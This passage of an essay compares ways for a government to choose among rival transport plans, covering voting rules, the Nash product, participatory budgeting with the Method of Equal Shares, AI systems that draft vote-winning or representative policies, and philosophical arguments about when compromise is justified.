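| Nash product (the three scores multiplied) | 140 | 135 | 216 | C |

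A majority vote counts every first choice equally but doesn't account for how much people stand to lose, so A would still win if it scored 0 for anti-poverty groups. If the option with the highest total wins, a point counts the same whoever receives it, so a large gain for one group can outweigh a serious loss for another.

The worst-off rule treats a plan as fair if no group does badly under it, and ignores everything else. If a plan E scored 10 for environmental groups, 5 for anti-poverty groups and 10 for commuters, C would still win because its lowest score is 6. Yet E would score 4 points higher than C for two groups and only 1 point lower for the third.

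The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Because it multiplies the scores, doubling one group's score counts as much as doubling another's, and an extra point raises the product most when it goes to the group with the lowest score. It favours balanced plans without ignoring large gains, so E would beat C by 500 to 216. Halving every emissions score changed the winner under the ministry's weighted sum, but it halves all three Nash products and leaves C first.

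The Nash product does depend on the starting point, however, because in Nash's theory each side's score is its gain over what it would have without an agreement. Suppose commuters would score 5 if the government did nothing, and the other two groups would score 0. Then A gives gains of 10, 2 and 2, C gives 6, 6 and 1, and A has the higher product, 40 to 36. Officials who use this rule therefore have to decide what would happen without a plan, and the groups have good reason to argue about it.

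The form of the ballot can matter just as much. If residents could vote for every plan that gave them at least a 6, everyone would vote for C, two-thirds for A, and one-third for B.

### Sharing out a budget

A government can also compromise by dividing money among projects, so that each group gets some of its favourites. Cities do this in participatory budgeting, and most use the "greedy" method, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out.

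The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend. Sixty of them want three road repairs and 40 want a cycle path, and each project costs €30,000. The greedy method, which funds projects in order of votes, pays for all three repairs and no path. Under Equal Shares, each resident has €1,000, so the 60 can afford two repairs and the 40 can buy the path for €750 each. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the full procedure, which at each step funds the project with the most votes after giving less weight to supporters who can't afford an equal part of the cost.

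The Swiss town of Aarau used the method in June 2023 to spend 50,000 francs. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* (Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues, 2024) reports that it funded 17 projects, where the greedy method would have funded seven. By the paper's measure, it represented 58% of individual voters, compared with 41% for the greedy method. Residents who answered a survey afterwards rated their acceptance of the result at 8.4 out of 10 and their satisfaction at 6.4. One would expect acceptance to exceed satisfaction after a compromise, but the survey had no comparison group. In Ehrendingen, another Swiss municipality, people rated their acceptance of an ordinary majority vote on the annual budget at 9.2.

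*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes a better comparison, an experiment with 180 students in Zurich. The students voted on 24 imaginary projects, then saw the results of the two methods, labelled only A and B. They rated the fairness of Equal Shares at 3.61 out of 5 and of the greedy method at 2.99. The researchers then gave them one of three explanations: how the methods work, how well each result matched people's votes, or how each divided the money among districts and types of project. Afterwards, the rating for Equal Shares rose to 3.93, while the rating for the greedy method barely changed.

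The link between winning and satisfaction was less than half as strong under Equal Shares. This could mean that the method makes losing less disappointing, although the researchers did not report a test of the difference. Students still cared most about getting a good result. When they chose which method should apply, knowing the choice affected their own pay, differences in satisfaction predicted their choice better than differences in fairness.

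Other Swiss evidence also suggests that a fair vote does little for losers unless it changes what they get. *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy* (Haenggli Fricker and Weil, 2023) found, in an experiment with imagined local decisions, that letting citizens propose projects and vote on them raised perceived legitimacy but did not narrow the gap between winners and losers. In Ehrendingen, voters who opposed the budget but thought the process fair still accepted the result less than satisfied winners did, though there were only eight of them.

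Equal Shares also has drawbacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) compared the methods on 35 real votes and found that Equal Shares gave more to the least satisfied minority but lowered average satisfaction. It also tended to fund smaller projects, and it is harder to explain. For the road plan, the method could divide a fund for local improvements but not a toll that everyone has to pay.

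### Democratic AI

Researchers have also trained an AI system to design a policy that people would vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four play an online investment game for real money. In every round, one player received 10 coins, and the others each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players. After ten rounds with each of two referees, the players voted for the one they wanted in the last few rounds.

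The team first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. Then it used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a referee to win as many of these simulated players' votes as possible. Real players preferred this referee to three standard schemes, giving it 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against paying players in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5% against paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they put in. It did not beat this last scheme when the three poorer players started with only 2 coins each.

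The winning scheme combined ideas from the political left and right. It mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped the poorer players, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The team also trained 61 former players for about an hour to do the same job and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63% of new players preferred the AI system's scheme.

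The system was designed to win votes rather than find a compromise, yet it did not simply serve the majority. A second version, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, came closer to doing so. When players started with unequal amounts, it took from the richest player to pay the other three. The richest player then stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and 57% of the real players preferred the original version.

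The first system accommodated the minority because the minority could withhold money. A poor driver who must pay a toll to get to work has no such power, so a system that seeks votes would have less reason to protect her. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest building protection for minorities into the system's goal. They also deny that their results support "AI government".

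Players knew the schemes only as referee A and referee B and had tried both before voting, so their votes show which results people prefer after experiencing them. Residents can't try each road plan ten times before they choose, and they would know that an AI system had designed it.

### Several statements instead of one

In the 2016 Brexit referendum, voters could choose only between remaining in the European Union and leaving it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that intermediate options might have had much more support. A language model can write new options and predict how much each person would agree with them.

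"Generative Social Choice" describes a system that returns several statements, in proportion to how many people hold each view, whereas the Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view are entitled to one of them. The system looks for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly, assigns it to them, sets those people aside, and repeats the process with the rest. If its predictions of people's support are accurate, the final list is guaranteed not to ignore any group of 20 or more with a strongly shared view.

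The team tested the system on abortion. It collected written opinions from 100 Americans, produced five statements, and matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. But it is much easier to agree that a statement describes your view than to accept a policy based on someone else's.

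The length of the list determines whether a compromise appears on it. With room for only one transport plan, this method would choose C, because the plan has to suit everyone and C has the highest minimum score. With room for three, each group could have its own plan, so the list would contain A for environmental groups, B for anti-poverty groups and A again for commuters, but not C. A longer list shows a government the disagreement more accurately, but ministers who want a compromise have to ask for one.

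### Experiments on compromise outcomes

A few experiments have tested how people react when the outcome is a compromise. *Support for Compromise in Principle and in Practice* used real bargains in the US Congress over domestic violence, education and health care. Participants saw the process as more legitimate when a bill was described as a compromise in which both sides made concessions, particularly if they were ideologically opposed to the outcome. They were disappointed when a bill failed because members refused to compromise. This is encouraging evidence for losers' consent, but elected politicians made these compromises, and the effect may not hold for compromises recommended by AI systems.

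*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) tested compromises written by AI. Participants ranked four kinds of compromise along with the view opposed to their own, and they always ranked a compromise first. The two methods in which the model reasoned in steps and then revised its text after feedback together received 77% of first choices, while a single simple instruction received 5%. Participants could not choose their own side's view, so the study does not show whether they would prefer an AI compromise to getting their own way.

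*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman and Shapiro, 2025) used language models to find texts that a majority would prefer to the status quo, but tested them in simulations. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), 19.6% of proposals from players labelled as AI led to an agreement, compared with 20.7% from players labelled as human. Coalitions broke up 18.0% of the time when both partners had the AI label and 13.4% when both had the human label. These results are exploratory, but an AI label might do little to stop people accepting a deal and still make the deal less stable.

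No published experiment appears to compare a compromise offered by an AI system with the policy the same system scores highest. Researchers could make this comparison by asking people to rank plans like A, B and C, then telling each person one of five things, chosen at random: an AI system chose A, officials chose A, an AI system chose C, officials chose C, or representatives of the three groups agreed on C after an AI system proposed it. Everyone would see the same scores, rate the fairness of the process and, as in Fulay and colleagues' study, say whether they would abide by the decision.

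The results for anti-poverty supporters would show how much a compromise raises acceptance among the losers, and the other results would show how much it lowers acceptance among everyone else, which may be a lot. Moving from A to C gives anti-poverty groups 4 points but takes 4 from environmental groups and 1 from commuters. If acceptance rose in step with people's scores, C would slightly lower average acceptance. It would raise the average only if a point mattered more to people with low scores. Comparing the last two groups in the experiment would show whether people value a compromise more when somebody made a concession. Who proposed the plan probably has a small effect. To detect a difference of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, the study would need roughly 350 people from the losing side in each group compared, assuming ratings had a standard deviation of 0.28.

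### Reasons to compromise

The simplest reason to compromise is that a minister who can't get A through parliament can achieve some of her goals with C. Compromise also reduces what the losing side gives up. In the Swedish experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues, what people got affected their acceptance far more than how officials decided, so changing a plan may be more useful than explaining it better.

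Some philosophers think there is also a principled reason to compromise. According to May, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that citizens should accommodate one another's reasonable views as far as they can. They suggested, for example, that any public funding for abortion should come only from the taxes of people who support a right to abortion. *Democratic Respect and Compromise*, by the political theorist Christian Rostbøll, argues that a compromise can make a policy more legitimate than a majority decision alone would, because compromising treats opponents as fellow rulers.

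May disagrees. He imagines a politician called Jane who holds the best position on an issue and has just won a decisive majority. Her opponents' disagreement gives her no reason to think she is wrong, and she doesn't need their votes, so he sees no reason for her to adopt a worse policy. If a compromise turns out to be fairer than her original position, she should change her mind about which position is best. Similarly, a ministry that applies the Nash product rule from the table and adopts C because it scores highest has accepted a theory of fairness under which C is the best plan, so it has not compromised in May's sense.

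*What does morality require when we disagree?* argues that people have a moral reason to accept democratic decisions they oppose, which is possible only if disagreement can change what they ought to do overall. If disagreement can give them a reason to accept the result of a vote, it can also give them a reason to accept a compromise. The argument treats compromise as one acceptable procedure alongside voting, delegating to experts and tossing a coin, so it does not by itself explain why a majority should choose compromise over a vote.

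In *Must We Compromise?* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political theorist Jonathan Benson offers a more limited defence of compromise. He argues that letting everyone vote, campaign and debate can respect them as equals even without compromise, and that compromise can weaken democracy if voters no longer know who is responsible for a policy. But he thinks Rostbøll's argument works well for permanent minorities, groups that almost never win. He also discusses Daniel Weinstock's view that concessions can make up for unequal political influence. Both arguments are especially strong for people who keep losing under an AI system's fixed weights.

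### Limits of compromise

Some disputes concern rights that nobody should trade. May cites the American compromises of 1820 and 1850, which allowed slavery in some territories. He argues that they would have been morally unacceptable even if abolitionists could not have avoided them. He contrasts them with South Africa's interim constitution, which gave cabinet seats to every party with more than 10% of the vote and violated no fundamental democratic principle. Multiplying scores cannot distinguish between these cases, so a ministry has to rule out plans that violate rights before it compares the rest.

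A compromise can also be worse than either of the options it falls between. A city might reasonably build a rail line or spend the money on buses, but a line that stops halfway to the centre would waste most of the money. A rule that always favours balanced options can make such a plan look attractive if the scores don't reflect that waste.

People who expect a compromise also have a reason to exaggerate. First Things' *Abortion and Political Compromise* describes, and then disputes, the argument that campaigners should make unyielding demands to get a better deal. In the transport example, environmental groups could make A win by claiming that C was worth only 3 to them instead of 6, because C's Nash product would fall from 216 to 108, below A's 140. This wouldn't affect a majority vote, since these groups already rank A first. Uncooperative AI representatives gained influence in a similar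 way in the study by Anthis and colleagues. The ministry can reduce the problem by basing scores on measured effects, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide and euros per household, rather than on what groups say a plan is worth to them.

The objection most specific to AI is that nobody concedes anything when a computer finds the compromise. Rostbøll bases the extra legitimacy on the act of compromising, which doesn't happen if the AI system calculates C and an official publishes it. The anti-poverty groups still get a better policy, but they have no sign that their opponents respected them.

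A government can answer this objection by using the AI system to help find a compromise but having people make the concession. Representatives of the three groups could receive C as a draft, change it, and publicly say whether they accept it. If they can't agree, ministers who prefer A could still adopt C and explain that they gave up their first choice because A would have treated poor households too badly.

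### Choosing what to offer

A government should recommend a single plan when that plan wins under nearly all the weights and rules that people defend, when the alternatives would violate someone's rights, or when an emergency leaves no time to choose. Offering a compromise in these cases would make the policy worse or suggest that a settled question was still open.

A compromise is a good offer when it lowers the total score only slightly and greatly helps a group that would otherwise lose badly. Judged by the scores, C meets this test, since it triples the score of anti-poverty groups and barely lowers the total. The case for C is stronger if poor households also lost the last few decisions on housing and energy. If they usually win, the government has less reason to give up the plan with the highest total.

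Compromise can also span several decisions. The government could adopt A for roads and give more weight to household costs in its next housing plan. That would avoid a series of mediocre policies, but anti-poverty groups would need a public commitment, because a later government could forget the promise.

The government should offer several options when the rival plans are all coherent, when reasonable rules for choosing among them produce different winners, and when an elected body has time to decide. The road plan meets these conditions. The ministry could send A, B and C to parliament, show which plan wins under each rule, recommend one, and explain why.
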